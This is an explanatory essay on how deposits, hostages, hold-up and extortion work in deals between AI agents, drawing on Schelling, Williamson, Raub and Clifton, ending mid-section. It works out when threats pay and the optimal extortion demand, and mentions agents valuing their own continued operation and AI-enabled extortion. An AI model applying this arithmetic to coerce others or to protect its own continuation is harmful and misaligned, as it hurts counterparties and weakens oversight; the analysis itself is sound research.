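# How mutual stakes and hostages shape conflict between advanced AI systems

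## What stakes, hostages and extortion are

A stake is anything an agent, or the person or organisation it acts for, values and could lose. Economists study how stakes encourage people to keep agreements, because someone who would forfeit money by breaking a promise has a reason to keep it. Stakes also expose their owners to threats, which game theorists study. Both effects are now relevant to AI systems because people have begun to let them negotiate.

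Suppose one firm's AI agent sells machine parts to another firm's agent, which buys them for a factory. The seller's agent has placed a $20,000 deposit with an escrow service, which will pay the money to the buyer if a shipment arrives late. The agent also has a public record of 900 orders delivered on time, and its firm has spent months writing software that works only with this buyer's ordering system. All three give the seller's agent a reason to deliver on time, because a late shipment would lose it the deposit and spoil its record, and the software would be worthless if the buyer left.

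The buyer's agent can also use these stakes against the seller. It can change the delivery address at the last moment so that the parts arrive late, then collect the deposit. This is a contrived breach, which means provoking or inventing a violation in order to take what the other side has put up. It can threaten to post a false complaint unless the price falls. Or it can wait until the software is finished and then demand a discount, since the seller has nowhere else to use it. The deposit, the record and the software are the same in both stories, but the stories differ in who can take or destroy them, and on what grounds.

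The seller's agent is the holder of these stakes, and the firm it acts for is its principal.

### Where the idea comes from

The economist Thomas Schelling put threats and promises into one theory. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) argued that a party must visibly and permanently give up some of its own freedom to make another believe what it says it will do. Corporations, for instance, have a "right" to be sued, without which nobody would lend to them. Schelling mentions hostages in only one line of a footnote: "In an earlier age, hostages were exchanged." In the next footnote, he warns that being unable to make a binding promise can protect a person from extortion, as the secret ballot protects a voter who could otherwise be forced to prove how they voted.

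Oliver Williamson applied the idea of hostages to ordinary commerce in his 1983 article "Credible Commitments: Using Hostages to Support Exchange". In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) listed hostages alongside audits and private dispute settlement as ways for trading partners to reassure each other. He treated such reassurance separately from credible threats, which he associated with rivalry between states and between firms.

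*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, applies the theory of threats to AI. It examines how conflict between powerful AI systems might arise. Clifton expects these systems to differ from people in how well they can commit themselves, modify themselves and model one another. Little research since then has directly applied Williamson's work on hostages to AI systems, so conclusions that connect the two are mostly inferences.

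### Hostages, specific investments and hold-up

A hostage, in this sense, is a stake placed so that its owner loses it if they break a promise. The $20,000 deposit is a plain example, but hostages can also be informal. Raub's *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (2009) gives the example of an employee who buys a house near a new job. Quitting early for a distant job would mean the cost and upheaval of another move, so the employer can spend money on training the employee with less fear of losing that investment.

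The seller's software is a specific investment, meaning spending that keeps its full value only while dealings with one partner continue. Many suppliers may compete for a contract at the start, but once the winner has made such an investment, the two sides depend on each other and the competition is gone. Tadelis and Williamson (2012), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, call this change the Fundamental Transformation.

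It makes hold-up possible, in which one party demands better terms from a partner who has already made a specific investment. Yao, Ye and colleagues (2026) give a numerical example in *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* A supplier can spend $8,000 to adapt a unit to one customer, which raises its value to that customer from $10,000 to $22,000. Nobody else can use the unit. Once the supplier has spent the money, the customer offers $1,000. The supplier accepts, because it loses $7,000 by accepting and would lose $8,000 by refusing. A supplier that expects this won't adapt the unit, so both it and the customer miss out on a share of the $4,000 they could have gained together ($12,000 of extra value less the $8,000 cost).

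### Why a contract may not settle it

The customer could have promised a fair price and kept the promise, but Williamson assumes that some parties will not. He uses the word "opportunism" for self-interest that extends to deceit and bad faith. In his view, most people do what they say most of the time, but some will abandon the spirit of a deal when an unforeseen event puts a lot of money at stake and they can profit by doing so. Hold-up can occur even without deceit, since the $1,000 offer breaks no rule and contains no lie.

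A contract that covered every contingency would remove the problem, but nobody can foresee everything that might happen in a complicated deal, and the parties fight over the gaps. Courts are often too slow, or know too little about the business, to fill those gaps well. Tadelis and Williamson treat specific investment as hazardous only when the contract is incomplete, a disturbance is large enough to tempt someone, and courts cannot repair the damage.

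Sometimes two parties cannot write a contract because no court could verify the facts it would depend on. In the game that Yao and colleagues describe, the customer can see whether the supplier adapted the unit, but a court cannot verify it, so a contract cannot make the price depend on it. Courts are still useful as a last resort, because the possibility of going to one limits how hard either side can press the other.

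AI agents may make proof harder. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), which applies transaction cost economics to them, observes that the model doing a job and the records needed to defend its work can be held by different organisations. A firm in a dispute over its agent's conduct might then depend on another firm's evidence. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) also points out that in many deals one agent pays early and collects its larger benefit later, which exposes it to hold-up in the meantime.

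### Telling extortion from trade and retaliation

Extortion is demanding payment from a target by threatening harm that the threatener would otherwise have no reason to cause. It resembles trade if we consider only the payoffs. In each, one side hands something over and both sides end up better off than if they had failed to agree.

The essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* distinguishes trade from extortion by comparing each to a default, roughly what each party would have done if it were just pursuing its own interests. Trade leaves both parties better off than the default. Extortion threatens to leave the target worse off than the default, and carrying out the threat usually hurts the threatener too. Retaliation also hurts both sides, but only in response to a harmful or uncooperative act. A parts buyer who offers a larger order for a lower price is trading. If the buyer posts a truthful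 complaint about a late shipment, that is retaliation, and threatening to post a false one is extortion.

A counterthreat is harm that the target can do in return if the threatener goes ahead. For example, the seller's agent might publish the messages in which the buyer's agent demanded its discount. People tend to find counterthreats more acceptable than the threats they answer, partly because counterthreats count as retaliation.

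Whether an act counts as extortion depends on the default it is compared with, and people disagree about defaults. Hardin notes in *Blackmailing for Mutual Good* that "blackmail" once meant the tribute that English farmers paid to Scottish border chieftains for safety from raids. The same cattle paid for a service if the chieftains were guarding the farmers against other raiders, but were extorted if the raids were the chieftains' own. Philosophers call this the problem of choosing a baseline. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* notes that most accounts of coercion since Robert Nozick's 1969 essay posit a baseline. But a baseline can describe what usually happens or what ought to happen, and these can give opposite verdicts. Even a law against leaving strangers to drown counts as extortion if the default is the behavior of a pure egoist, who would have walked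 past.

Hold-up falls in the blurred region between hard bargaining and threats. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Notes to Coercion* mention a drug dealer who will stop supplying an addicted regular customer unless the customer assaults someone. The dealer threatens only to withhold a sale, and a parts buyer who says "ten per cent off, or we stop ordering" likewise threatens only to withhold a purchase. The buyer's demand is hard bargaining if the default is no dealings at all, but it threatens a loss if the default is the dealings that both firms expected when the seller wrote its software.

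Whether a buyer's threat to leave is bargaining or extortion depends on what the buyer would do if the threat had no chance of working. If another supplier is cheaper, the buyer would benefit from leaving anyway, and the demand is ordinary bargaining. If leaving would cost the buyer money as well, the demand comes close to extortion. A rougher test is whether an agent would like to be known for always refusing that kind of proposal. If so, it is probably facing extortion, because giving in to extortion invites more of it, as *Factors of extortion scenarios* argues, while a good bargain invites more bargains.

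### The one-shot threat game

An example in the same essay shows a weakness in threats of this kind. Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice has a button that costs her $500 to press and destroys all of Bob's money. She threatens to press it unless Bob pays her $1,000. They will never meet again, and nobody else is watching.

| What happens | Alice ends with | Bob ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 |
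| Alice threatens, Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Alice threatens, Bob refuses, Alice backs down | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Alice threatens, Bob refuses, Alice presses the button | $9,500 | $0 |

Once Bob has refused, pressing the button can't change his answer and would only leave Alice with $9,500 instead of $10,000, so she backs down. Bob can work this out in advance, so he refuses, and the threat earns Alice nothing.

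Game theorists express this through two kinds of equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing strategy alone. "Alice threatens and will press if refused; Bob pays" is a Nash equilibrium, since refusing would leave Bob with nothing instead of $9,000, and $11,000 is the most Alice can get. But it relies on Alice pressing after a refusal, which she would not do when the moment came. A subgame perfect equilibrium rules this out by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game onward, including after Bob refuses. Clifton concludes that, by this standard, rational agents who meet only once never carry out threats.

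Promises fail for the same reason. A customer who promises $15,000 for an adapted unit has no incentive to pay it once the supplier has spent money on the adaptation that it can't recover. Alice and the customer both lack a credible commitment, which is a promise or threat that others have reason to expect its maker to carry out.

Clifton describes several ways a threat can become credible after all. An agent that deals with others repeatedly can build a record of following through. People also punish others even when they lose by doing so, which the theory rules out. In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing, and people typically reject unfair offers. A threatener can also commit in advance by removing the option to back down or attaching a penalty to it.

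That last route often uses a stake. Schelling imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would then cost him a total of $22,000, so the seller has to believe his limit. The $5,000 is a stake like the parts seller's deposit, but it backs a demand. Extortion can also need a believable promise. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that ransomware works better when the hacker can credibly commit to restoring the victim's data after payment.

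Current AI models can follow this backward reasoning closely. Yao and colleagues had two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, play the hold-up game as buyer and seller, each instructed to maximise its principal's profit. The seller adapted the unit in all 288 games where the buyer had an option to purchase at $15,000 and could not renegotiate. No seller did so in the 864 games with either no contract, a non-binding reference price or an option that the buyer could ignore. People were less consistent in an earlier laboratory experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz, where sellers invested in 41.5% of pairs without a contract and 67.2% with a renegotiable option, though the comparison is loose because the two studies used different protocols. Yao and colleagues also asked model sellers who had supposedly already adapted the unit whether they would take a very low offer, and they accepted. At least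 in this game, the models did not reject unfair offers to punish the buyer, as people sometimes do.

### What an AI system can have at stake

Researchers have no settled list of what an AI system could lose, but the definitions suggest dividing these things into what the principal owns and what the system itself pursues.

Most of what today's agents handle belongs to their principals: money in accounts and deposits, computing resources, passwords, private data, reputation, and relationships with particular partners, along with the software built for them. An agent protects these because it was instructed or trained to. In the hold-up experiment, the $8,000 belonged to the firm, and the seller cared about it because it was prompted to maximise the firm's profit. A deposit therefore restrains an agent only to the extent that the agent's goals match its principal's interests. An agent that is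 indifferent to the deposit will not behave better to keep it or pay to save it, although a threatener can still take the demand to the principal.

The system may pursue something as modest as finishing its current task. It could also pursue goals that training instilled unintentionally, and things that help with almost any goal, such as staying in operation and keeping access to computing power. The most serious targets for threats are the things an agent values for their own sake. Clifton discusses surrogate goals, which are added goals meant to draw threats away from these things, and warns that threats could be especially damaging among powerful agents that represent human values. If a system shares its principal's values, a threat against those values can influence both of them.

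Reputation can fall on either side of the division. Under Agent2Agent, a protocol that lets agents from different firms find and call one another, each agent has a published card that lists its identity and capabilities. The 900 punctual deliveries might improve the reputation of that card, the firm behind it or the underlying model, which many other firms may also use. A false complaint would hurt a different party in each case.

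## How a hostage makes a promise believable

A hostage makes a promise believable when the hostage's owner would lose more by breaking the promise than by keeping it. Suppose the seller's agent earns its firm $3,000 by delivering a shipment as agreed. Because the buyer pays in advance, the agent could instead make $12,000 by selling the parts to someone else and keeping both payments. A buyer that expects this won't order, and the seller earns nothing.

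Game theorists call this a Trust Game. One player decides whether to trust, and the other then decides whether to keep or abuse that trust. Raub adds an earlier move, in which the player who wants to be trusted can post a hostage that it loses only if it cheats. The hostage works if its owner values it at more than the extra profit from cheating, which here is $9,000. With $20,000 in escrow, selling the parts elsewhere would turn a $12,000 profit into an $8,000 loss. The buyer can work this out and places the order, so the seller gains by voluntarily posting the deposit. In this simple version, it makes no difference whether the buyer receives the forfeited money or nobody does.

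A hostage can be a secret instead of property. Raub borrows an example from Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), in which a kidnapper has lost their nerve and wants to free a prisoner, but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner can make a promise of silence believable by confessing to something shameful, or doing something shameful in front of the kidnapper, so that both of them have a secret to protect. But the kidnapper can also use the prisoner's secret to blackmail them for other things.

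### How large a hostage can be

Honest sellers are sometimes late, and they lose their deposits when they are. Raub also describes a fuller model in which things can go wrong by chance, and the owner then loses the hostage despite having behaved well. Without this risk a deposit could be as large as anyone liked, but with it the hostage has an upper limit as well as a lower one.

Suppose one honest shipment in ten arrives late because of bad weather, and the escrow service can't tell these delays from cheating. An honest seller then loses a tenth of its deposit per order on average. If the deposit is more than $30,000, that loss exceeds the $3,000 profit, and the seller won't post it. If the deposit is less than $10,000, it no longer deters cheating, because an honest seller keeps only nine-tenths of it on average. Any deposit between those figures works, but the range narrows as accidents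 become more common. When one honest shipment in four is late, only a deposit of exactly $12,000 works. If delays are more common than that, no deposit works unless the buyer also pays a higher price.

Accidents also make it matter who receives the hostage. When accidents are rare, the buyer only needs to know that the seller has a reason to behave. But if the buyer will often lose even when the seller is honest, Raub finds that the buyer will trust the seller only if the forfeited hostage compensates the buyer. Raub's example is contracts that require employees to repay training costs if they leave early. These contracts usually cover only part of the cost, which fits the idea of an upper limit.

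A hostage can also reveal who is reliable. In the fuller model, some of the people asking for trust have no opportunity to cheat, but the other side can't tell which ones. Posting a hostage identifies them only if they lose less by posting it than the others would. For example, an employee who buys a house near the current job gives up bargaining power if they expect an offer from a distant firm, but very little if they don't. Buying the house is therefore some evidence that the employee means to stay.

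### Williamson's model of an order the buyer can cancel

Raub takes the terms of the deal as given, but a hostage can also change the price. *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (Williamson, 1985) shows how, using an order that the buyer may cancel, in which the buyer makes the promise and posts the hostage.

The buyer orders one unit now and decides later whether to take it. By then it knows what the unit is worth to it, which could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal likelihood. (If 1 stands for $10,000, a price of 0.4 is $4,000.) Sellers can make the unit in two ways:

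- General-purpose equipment costs v₁ per unit. If the buyer cancels, the seller can use everything elsewhere and loses nothing.
- Special-purpose equipment costs only v₂ per unit to run, but the seller must first spend k on something that no other customer needs. It loses k if the buyer cancels.

Sellers compete for the order, so the price settles where the winner breaks even on average. Williamson gives only formulas, so the figures that follow are based on illustrative values of v₁ = 0.7, v₂ = 0.3 and k = 0.1.

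With general-purpose equipment, the seller charges 0.7. The buyer takes the unit only when it is worth more than that. This happens 30% of the time, and the buyer then gains 0.15 on average. The buyer's expected gain is 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045, or (1 − v₁)²/2 in general.

To see what special-purpose equipment could achieve at best, Williamson imagines that one firm owns both the factory and the sales business. That firm would finish the unit whenever it was worth more than the running cost of 0.3. Its expected gain is (1 − v₂)²/2 − k, or 0.245 − 0.1 = 0.145, which is over three times the gain from general-purpose equipment. Special-purpose equipment would have the lower total cost per finished unit for any k below 0.4, but it is the better choice only if k is below 0.2, because the firm spends k even on units it never finishes.

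If the two firms are separate again and the buyer can cancel for free, the seller has to recover its 0.1 from the orders that go ahead. The price p must then satisfy (1 − p)(p − v₂) = k, and the lowest such price is 0.5. Half of all orders go ahead, and each brings in 0.2 more than it costs to finish. The buyer gains (1 − 0.5)²/2 = 0.125, which is 0.02 less than the two firms gained when they were joined. The 0.02 is lost because the buyer cancels orders worth between 0.3 and 0.5, even though finishing them would cost less than they are worth.

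A hostage can close this gap. Let the buyer put up something that it values at h and loses if it cancels. The seller receives the hostage and values it at αh, where α is a number from 0 to 1. This α is the hostage's transferability, the share of its value to the buyer that the seller gains by taking it. The buyer now takes the unit whenever it is worth more than p − h, because cancelling costs h. If m stands for p − h, which is also the probability that the buyer cancels, the seller breaks even at

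p = v₂ + (k − αhm) / (1 − m).

If the hostage equals the sunk cost (h = k) and the seller values it fully (α = 1), the price reduces to p = v₂ + k, or 0.4. In effect, the buyer pays 0.1 whatever happens and another 0.3 if it takes the unit. So it takes the unit exactly when the unit is worth more than 0.3, as the single firm would. If the unit turns out to be worth 0.35, the buyer still pays 0.4, because losing 0.05 is better than losing a hostage worth 0.1. The buyer's expected gain is 0.7 × (0.65 − 0.4) − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.145, the best result possible.

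| Arrangement | Price | Buyer cancels if the unit is worth less than | Buyer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose equipment | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.045 |
| Special-purpose equipment, no hostage | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Special-purpose equipment, hostage of 0.1 that the seller values fully | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.145 |
| Buyer pays 0.1 for the special-purpose equipment and lends it to the seller | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.145 |

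The arrangement in the last row needs no hostage. If the special equipment is a mould that the buyer can collect and hand to another factory, the buyer can own it, and the seller risks nothing. This arrangement won't work when the investment is a building next to the buyer or the training of staff.

The seller breaks even under every arrangement, so the buyer gets the whole benefit of being believed. When negotiating the price, the buyer therefore wants the seller to know that the hostage is worth the full k. After signing, the buyer would rather have posted something less valuable.

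Some ordinary contracts may work like hostages even though no one calls them that. Williamson cites Victor Goldberg and John Erickson, who found a producer selling coke to a processing plant at about a quarter of the market price. The producer also owned the land under the plant, and Goldberg and Erickson guessed that it charged more than a fair rent. A high fixed payment with a low price per unit gives the plant a reason to keep buying, much as the risk of losing a deposit would.

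### The ugly princess

So far we have assumed that the seller values the hostage as much as the buyer does. This is nearly true of cash. An employee's house near the office is at the other extreme, because the employer gains nothing when the employee has to sell it and move.

Williamson calls this second kind of hostage an "ugly princess". A king who loves his two daughters equally and must send one as a hostage should send the ugly one. He has just as much reason to keep his word, but his rival has less reason to invent a grievance and keep her.

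This protection is expensive. If the buyer posts a hostage that it values at 0.1 and the seller values at nothing, the seller can no longer count on compensation for a cancelled order and raises its price to about 0.455. The buyer then cancels about 36% of the time and gains only about 0.108, less than the 0.125 it would gain with no hostage. The hostage still improves the buyer's decisions, making them almost as good as the single firm's, but the buyer loses 0.1 each time it cancels, and nobody receives it. With these costs, a hostage of any size that is worthless to the seller leaves the buyer worse off than no hostage. A hostage of 0.1 helps only if its transferability is above roughly 0.4.

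The result changes when cancellations are rare, because the buyer then seldom loses the hostage. Suppose the running cost is 0.05 instead of 0.3, so that nearly every unit is worth finishing. Without a hostage, the buyer cancels about 17% of the time and gains 0.344. With a hostage worth 0.1 to the buyer and nothing to the seller, the buyer cancels about 6% of the time and gains 0.346, only slightly more than without one.

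Williamson recommends using "ugly princesses", hostages that matter to the buyer but are worth little to the seller, for screening. Suppose demand is almost certain, but some buyers are bad credit risks and the seller can't tell which. A sound buyer can post a hostage that an unsound one would be afraid to lose. The sound buyer will almost never forfeit it, so little is wasted, and because it is worth little to the seller, the seller has no reason to seize it on a legal technicality.

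### How the taker can abuse a hostage

Cash equal to k is the best hostage if only the buyer's gain counts, but Williamson argues that it may leave the seller with too little interest in making the deal work. In the efficient contract, a seller that has already spent k (0.1 here) gets back 0.1 if the order goes ahead (a price of 0.4 less running costs of 0.3) and 0.1 if the buyer cancels, so it has no reason to prefer the sale. Any small advantage, such as a chance to use the factory for something else, could lead the seller to provoke a cancellation.

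The same formulas show how other hostages change the seller's incentives:

| Hostage | Buyer's expected gain | Seller gets back if the order goes ahead | Seller gets back if the buyer cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.125 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 0.1, worthless to the seller | 0.108 | 0.155 | 0 |
| 0.1, worth half as much to the seller | 0.129 | 0.124 | 0.050 |
| 0.05, worth the same to both | 0.142 | 0.131 | 0.050 |
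| 0.1, worth the same to both | 0.145 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The half-sized cash hostage looks like the best compromise. The buyer keeps most of the benefit, and the seller earns more than twice as much from a completed order as from a cancelled one. A hostage of 0.1 that loses half its value in transfer also gives the seller 0.05 on cancellation, but the buyer gains less because part of the hostage is wasted. Williamson also lists partial payment on cancellation as a possible compromise but doesn't work out the figures.

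A seller that prefers the hostage to the sale can deliberately cause a breach without openly breaking the contract. It might withhold information the buyer needs, or do the bare minimum when a problem requires more. Both are hard to prove. Williamson takes these examples from Kenneth Clarkson, Roger Miller and Timothy Muris, who used them to explain why courts sometimes refuse to enforce damages that the parties agreed on in advance. Other legal scholars doubted this explanation, but Williamson thought nobody had offered a better one.

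The buyer may also misjudge what the seller has invested. The right size for the hostage depends on k, and often only the seller knows k. A seller could spend 0.04, claim to have spent 0.1, then contrive a cancellation and keep a hostage of 0.1. Competition limits this cheating if the sellers are established firms, but not if some of them plan to disappear. The risk is greater when the seller could use its special equipment to enter the buyer's own market, because cancellation would then cost it little.

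Even a seller that is fully open about its costs can haggle. Long contracts have gaps, and some of their terms turn out to be mistaken, so the parties have to keep renegotiating. A seller holding a hostage has an extra advantage in these talks because it can threaten to treat a disagreement as a breach. Parties can limit haggling by agreeing in advance how they will settle disputes. Williamson quotes a 32-year coal contract between the Nevada Power Company and the Northwest Trading Company that defined a gap of more than 10% between the contract price and the market price as a hardship, gave the two sides 60 days to agree on a remedy, and sent them to arbitration if they failed. Parties can also limit haggling by each putting something at risk.

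A buyer can also reassure the seller without handing over anything, by spending money on showrooms and trained staff that are useful only for selling this product. Once the buyer has paid for them, each further unit costs it less to sell, so it will go ahead with orders that a buyer without them would cancel. A seller who knows this will charge less. The arrangement is still less efficient than the full cash hostage, because the seller has nothing to seize as compensation when the buyer does cancel.

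Franchise chains use a similar device. Benjamin Klein, whom Williamson quotes, describes franchisers that require outlet owners to rent their land from the chain on short leases. If an owner lets quality slip, the chain can end the lease, and the owner loses any money spent on the site that it can't recover. Williamson argues that owners may want such terms themselves, even though they can look like a powerful company imposing on a weak one. He imagines an inventor who sells the territories outright to independent owners. The owners then find that travelling customers judge every outlet by the reputation of the whole chain, so each owner can save money by cutting quality while the others bear most of the damage. They would want somebody to inspect them all and require a hostage from each. But a demand for a hostage can serve the people who post it only if the party that can take it has no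 reason to invent violations.

### Would anyone carry out the forfeit?

If taking a hostage would leave the taker worse off, the taker will back down, as Alice did with her button, so the owner can ignore the risk. But a taker that gains from taking the hostage will want to keep it even when the owner has behaved perfectly. One set of online study notes on Williamson's 1983 article *Credible Commitments* rejects the whole argument on the grounds that the taker will end up doing whatever is best for it at that point. The notes suggest in Williamson's defence that the article may predate the idea of subgame perfection, but Reinhard Selten introduced that idea in 1965.

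The objection holds when one party hands a hostage to the other in a single deal. Williamson's and Raub's models avoid it by assuming a fixed rule for who loses the hostage and when. The argument therefore depends on whether real arrangements can provide such a rule.

One way is to take the decision about forfeiture away from the taker. An escrow service can hold the deposit and release it according to instructions that neither side can change alone. With the employee's house, nobody has to decide anything. But automatic forfeiture doesn't prevent contrived breach, because an escrow service that checks only the arrival time will also pay a buyer that caused the delay.

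Repeated dealing can also discourage a taker from wrongly keeping a hostage, because the taker may lose future business. But hostages are most useful in dealings that will end, where the prospect of future trade is too weak to keep people honest, so this only partly solves the problem. Williamson notes that in Lester Telser's model of self-enforcing agreements, cooperation collapses if both sides know which deal will be the last. Neither has anything to lose by cheating in that deal, so neither has a reason to behave in the one before, and so on back to the first.

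Repetition can help even when only the taker expects to stay in business. A large buyer with hundreds of suppliers would lose more from a reputation for stealing deposits than it could gain by keeping any one deposit. A new supplier with no record can therefore make its promise believable by posting a deposit with that buyer, and the buyer's reputation keeps the deposit fairly safe.

An ugly princess is a hostage that has no value to the taker, who gains nothing by keeping it and loses nothing by returning it. Either choice is consistent with self-interest, so the theory doesn't predict which one the taker will make. Only experiments can show what people do when they are indifferent.

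### What people do in experiments

Kritikos and Tan (2005) tested this with torn banknotes in *Indenture as a Commitment Device in Self-Enforced Contracts*. A client tears a 20-mark note in two and gives one half to a worker. The worker decides whether to do a job, and the client then decides whether to hand over the other half. Half a note buys nothing, so a worker who takes it and does no work gains nothing. The client has already given up the 20 marks, so they have no financial reason to keep the second half.

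In the experiment, 128 students at a German university used torn notes and another 32 played a comparison game. Each student played seven rounds, each with a new anonymous partner drawn at random, so nobody could build a reputation. The job cost the worker between 5 and 15 marks and was worth between 25 and 40 marks to the client.

Clients offered the first half in 94% of cases, and workers who received it did the job 88% of the time. Clients then handed over the second half 97% of the time, although they would have lost nothing by refusing. They never gave it to a worker who had not done the job. In all, 79% of the possible deals went through.

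In the comparison game, the client could pay half the price in usable money at the start and the rest on delivery, so each side could profit by cheating. Completed deals fell from 63% in the first round to 6% in the last, whereas in the torn-note version with matching gains they rose from 69% to 88%. Most people who had nothing to gain or lose by breaking the deal kept it, which suggests that a taker can often be relied on to return a hostage it has no use for. Hostages that the taker values may be less safe, given the collapse in the comparison game, although cheating by either side could have caused it.

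Workers were also less willing to do the job when they could lose more. When the job was worth 25 marks to the client, 96% of workers did it if it cost them 5 marks, but only 81% did it if it cost them 15. The client's payment was 20 marks in both cases, so workers with the higher cost had less to gain from the job and more to lose if the client kept the second half of the payment. Kritikos and Tan found no sign that envy of the client's profit explained the refusals.

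Raub and Keren (1993) tested the theory of hostages more directly in *Hostages as a Commitment Device*. Their model predicts that people will cooperate by posting hostages when doing so forms a subgame perfect equilibrium. They also considered maximin strategies, in which a player chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Several experiments supported both ideas. In a companion article, *Resolving social conflicts through hostage posting*, Keren and Raub (1993) applied the idea of hostages to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do.

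Raub reviewed this work and later experiments, and reports that people trust and cooperate much more when a forfeited hostage compensates the person who was let down. In the simple Trust Game, compensation should make no difference, since a large enough hostage already removes the motive to cheat. Caution might explain the gap, because someone who isn't sure the other player will reason correctly will care about the worst outcome, which compensation makes less bad. This counts against using an ugly princess, which the other side has little reason to seize but which leaves them with nothing if its owner breaks the promise anyway.

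## When a stake makes its holder a target

The owner of a hostage agrees beforehand to the terms on which it can be lost, but most stakes come with no such terms. Suppose a firm's AI agent answers customers' questions using computers rented from one supplier, and the agent has adapted its software to that supplier's system. The arrangement is worth 100 a month to the firm after rent, compared with 60 at the next-best supplier. The current supplier can raise the rent by up to 40 a month before switching becomes the better choice.

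This is hold-up, and the supplier can extract at most 40. The agent can reduce that amount by keeping its software portable. If the agent could get 90 elsewhere, the supplier could demand no more than 10. The agent may also reasonably doubt a threat to leave if the supplier earns 15 a month from the firm and has no other customer waiting to take its place, since the supplier would lose that income by leaving.

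Now suppose the supplier also stores the firm's customer records, and without them the firm would make only 5 a month with any supplier. By threatening to delete the records, the supplier could demand up to 95. A threat to harm can support a larger demand than a threat to leave because the harm can extend to things the threatener never provided. If the supplier leaves, a good alternative limits the firm's loss, but another supplier is little help once the records are gone. A threat to harm is often harder to believe, however, because the supplier gains nothing by deleting the records, while it may have ordinary business reasons to drop a customer.

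### Three ratios for judging a threat

The essay *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* proposes three ratios for judging whether extortion is likely to work. It applies them to an example in which Alice threatens to destroy Bob's $10,000, at a cost of $500 to herself, unless he pays her $1,000.

| Ratio | In the example | Favors the threatener when |
|---|---|---|
| What Alice gains if Bob pays, divided by what she loses if she has to press the button | 1,000 / 500 = 2 | above 1 |
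| What Bob loses by paying, divided by how much more he loses if she presses it | 1,000 / 9,000 = 0.11 | below 1 |
| The harm to Bob, divided by the cost to Alice | 10,000 / 500 = 20 | above 1 |

The essay suggests that extortion works well only if all three ratios favor the threatener. If the button cost Alice $5,000, the first ratio would fall to 0.2 and the threat would hardly be worth making. If she demanded $9,000, the second ratio would rise to 9 and Bob would have little reason to pay, because he would lose nearly everything either way.

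The essay illustrates the third ratio with a button that destroys all of Alice's money as well as Bob's. But this also lowers the first ratio to 0.1, so the example doesn't show that the third ratio matters separately. When both people count their gains and losses in dollars, the third ratio follows from the other two. If the demand is more than Alice's cost and less than half of the harm to Bob, the harm must be more than twice her cost. The third ratio can matter separately when Alice wants something worth far more to her than to Bob, such as a password.

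### When a threat pays

The essay leaves open how credibility fits into this scheme, but simple arithmetic gives a partial answer. Suppose Alice commits to her threat by setting the button to go off unless Bob's money arrives. She gains $1,000 if he pays and loses $500 if he doesn't, so the threat is profitable on average if the chance that he pays is above one-third. In general, that chance must be above c / (c + d), where c is her cost of carrying out the threat and d is the amount she demands.

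Bob can't be sure that Alice has set the button. Paying costs him $1,000, while refusing costs him all $10,000 if the threat is real. He does better to pay if he thinks the chance that it's real is more than 10%. In general, his threshold is d / H, where d is the amount she demands and H is the harm she can do.

These thresholds contain the same information as the first two ratios. When the first ratio is above 1, Alice needs less than an even chance of being paid. When the second is below 1, Bob should pay even if he thinks Alice is more likely to be bluffing than not.

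Alice needs a higher chance of being paid if something, such as a criminal penalty or a counterthreat, raises her cost of carrying out the threat, and a lower chance if attacks become cheaper. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that if AI systems get better at hacking, including attacking one another, and defenses don't keep up, extortion could become cheaper, more widespread and harder to detect. If Alice's cost fell from $500 to $50, she would need only about a 5% chance of being paid.

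### What happens as the stake grows

Suppose Bob grows richer and Alice's button still costs her $500.

| What Alice can destroy | What she demands | Bob should pay if he thinks the risk is above | Alice gains if the chance of payment is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $1,000 | 10% | 33% |
| $100,000 | $1,000 | 1% | 33% |
| $100,000 | $3,000 | 3% | 14% |
| $100,000 | $10,000 | 10% | 5% |
| $100,000 | $200 | 0.2% | 71% |

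If the demand stays at $1,000, Bob should now pay even when he is almost certain that Alice is bluffing. If the demand also grows tenfold, he has no more reason to pay than before, but the threat is worthwhile for Alice even if it fails 19 times out of 20. With a demand of $3,000, Bob has more reason to pay than before, and Alice can tolerate more failures. In the last row, Bob owns $100,000 worth of things that Alice can destroy but has only $200 to give her. He would pay readily, but $200 is less than it costs her to carry out the threat, so she needs to be fairly sure of success.

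It therefore matters both how much a threatener can destroy and how much the holder can pay. Suppose Alice has no idea how seriously Bob will take her, so she treats his estimate of the risk as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Her average gain is then d(1 − d/H) − cd/H, which is highest when she demands (H − c)/2. If Bob has $10,000 that she can destroy and he can pay with, her best demand is $4,750, and she gains about $2,260 on average. If he has $100,000, her best demand is $49,750, and she gains about $24,750 on average. But if Bob can never pay more than $1,000, her average gain rises only from $850 to $985 when the amount she can destroy rises from $10,000 to $100,000.

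A rich target is hard to extort if others can damage little of what it has, because a sensible target won't give up more than it expects to lose by refusing.

All this assumes that a larger stake takes no more effort to destroy. If the effort required of Alice also grew tenfold, the thresholds would return to 10% and 33%. Burning ten warehouses takes more work than burning one, but deleting ten databases that share a password may take hardly any more than deleting one. An agent that protects everything valuable with a single safeguard is therefore more exposed than the value alone suggests.

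### Stakes that nobody else can use

Low transferability helps to protect an "ugly princess" from seizure, but it doesn't stop anyone from threatening to destroy such a stake.

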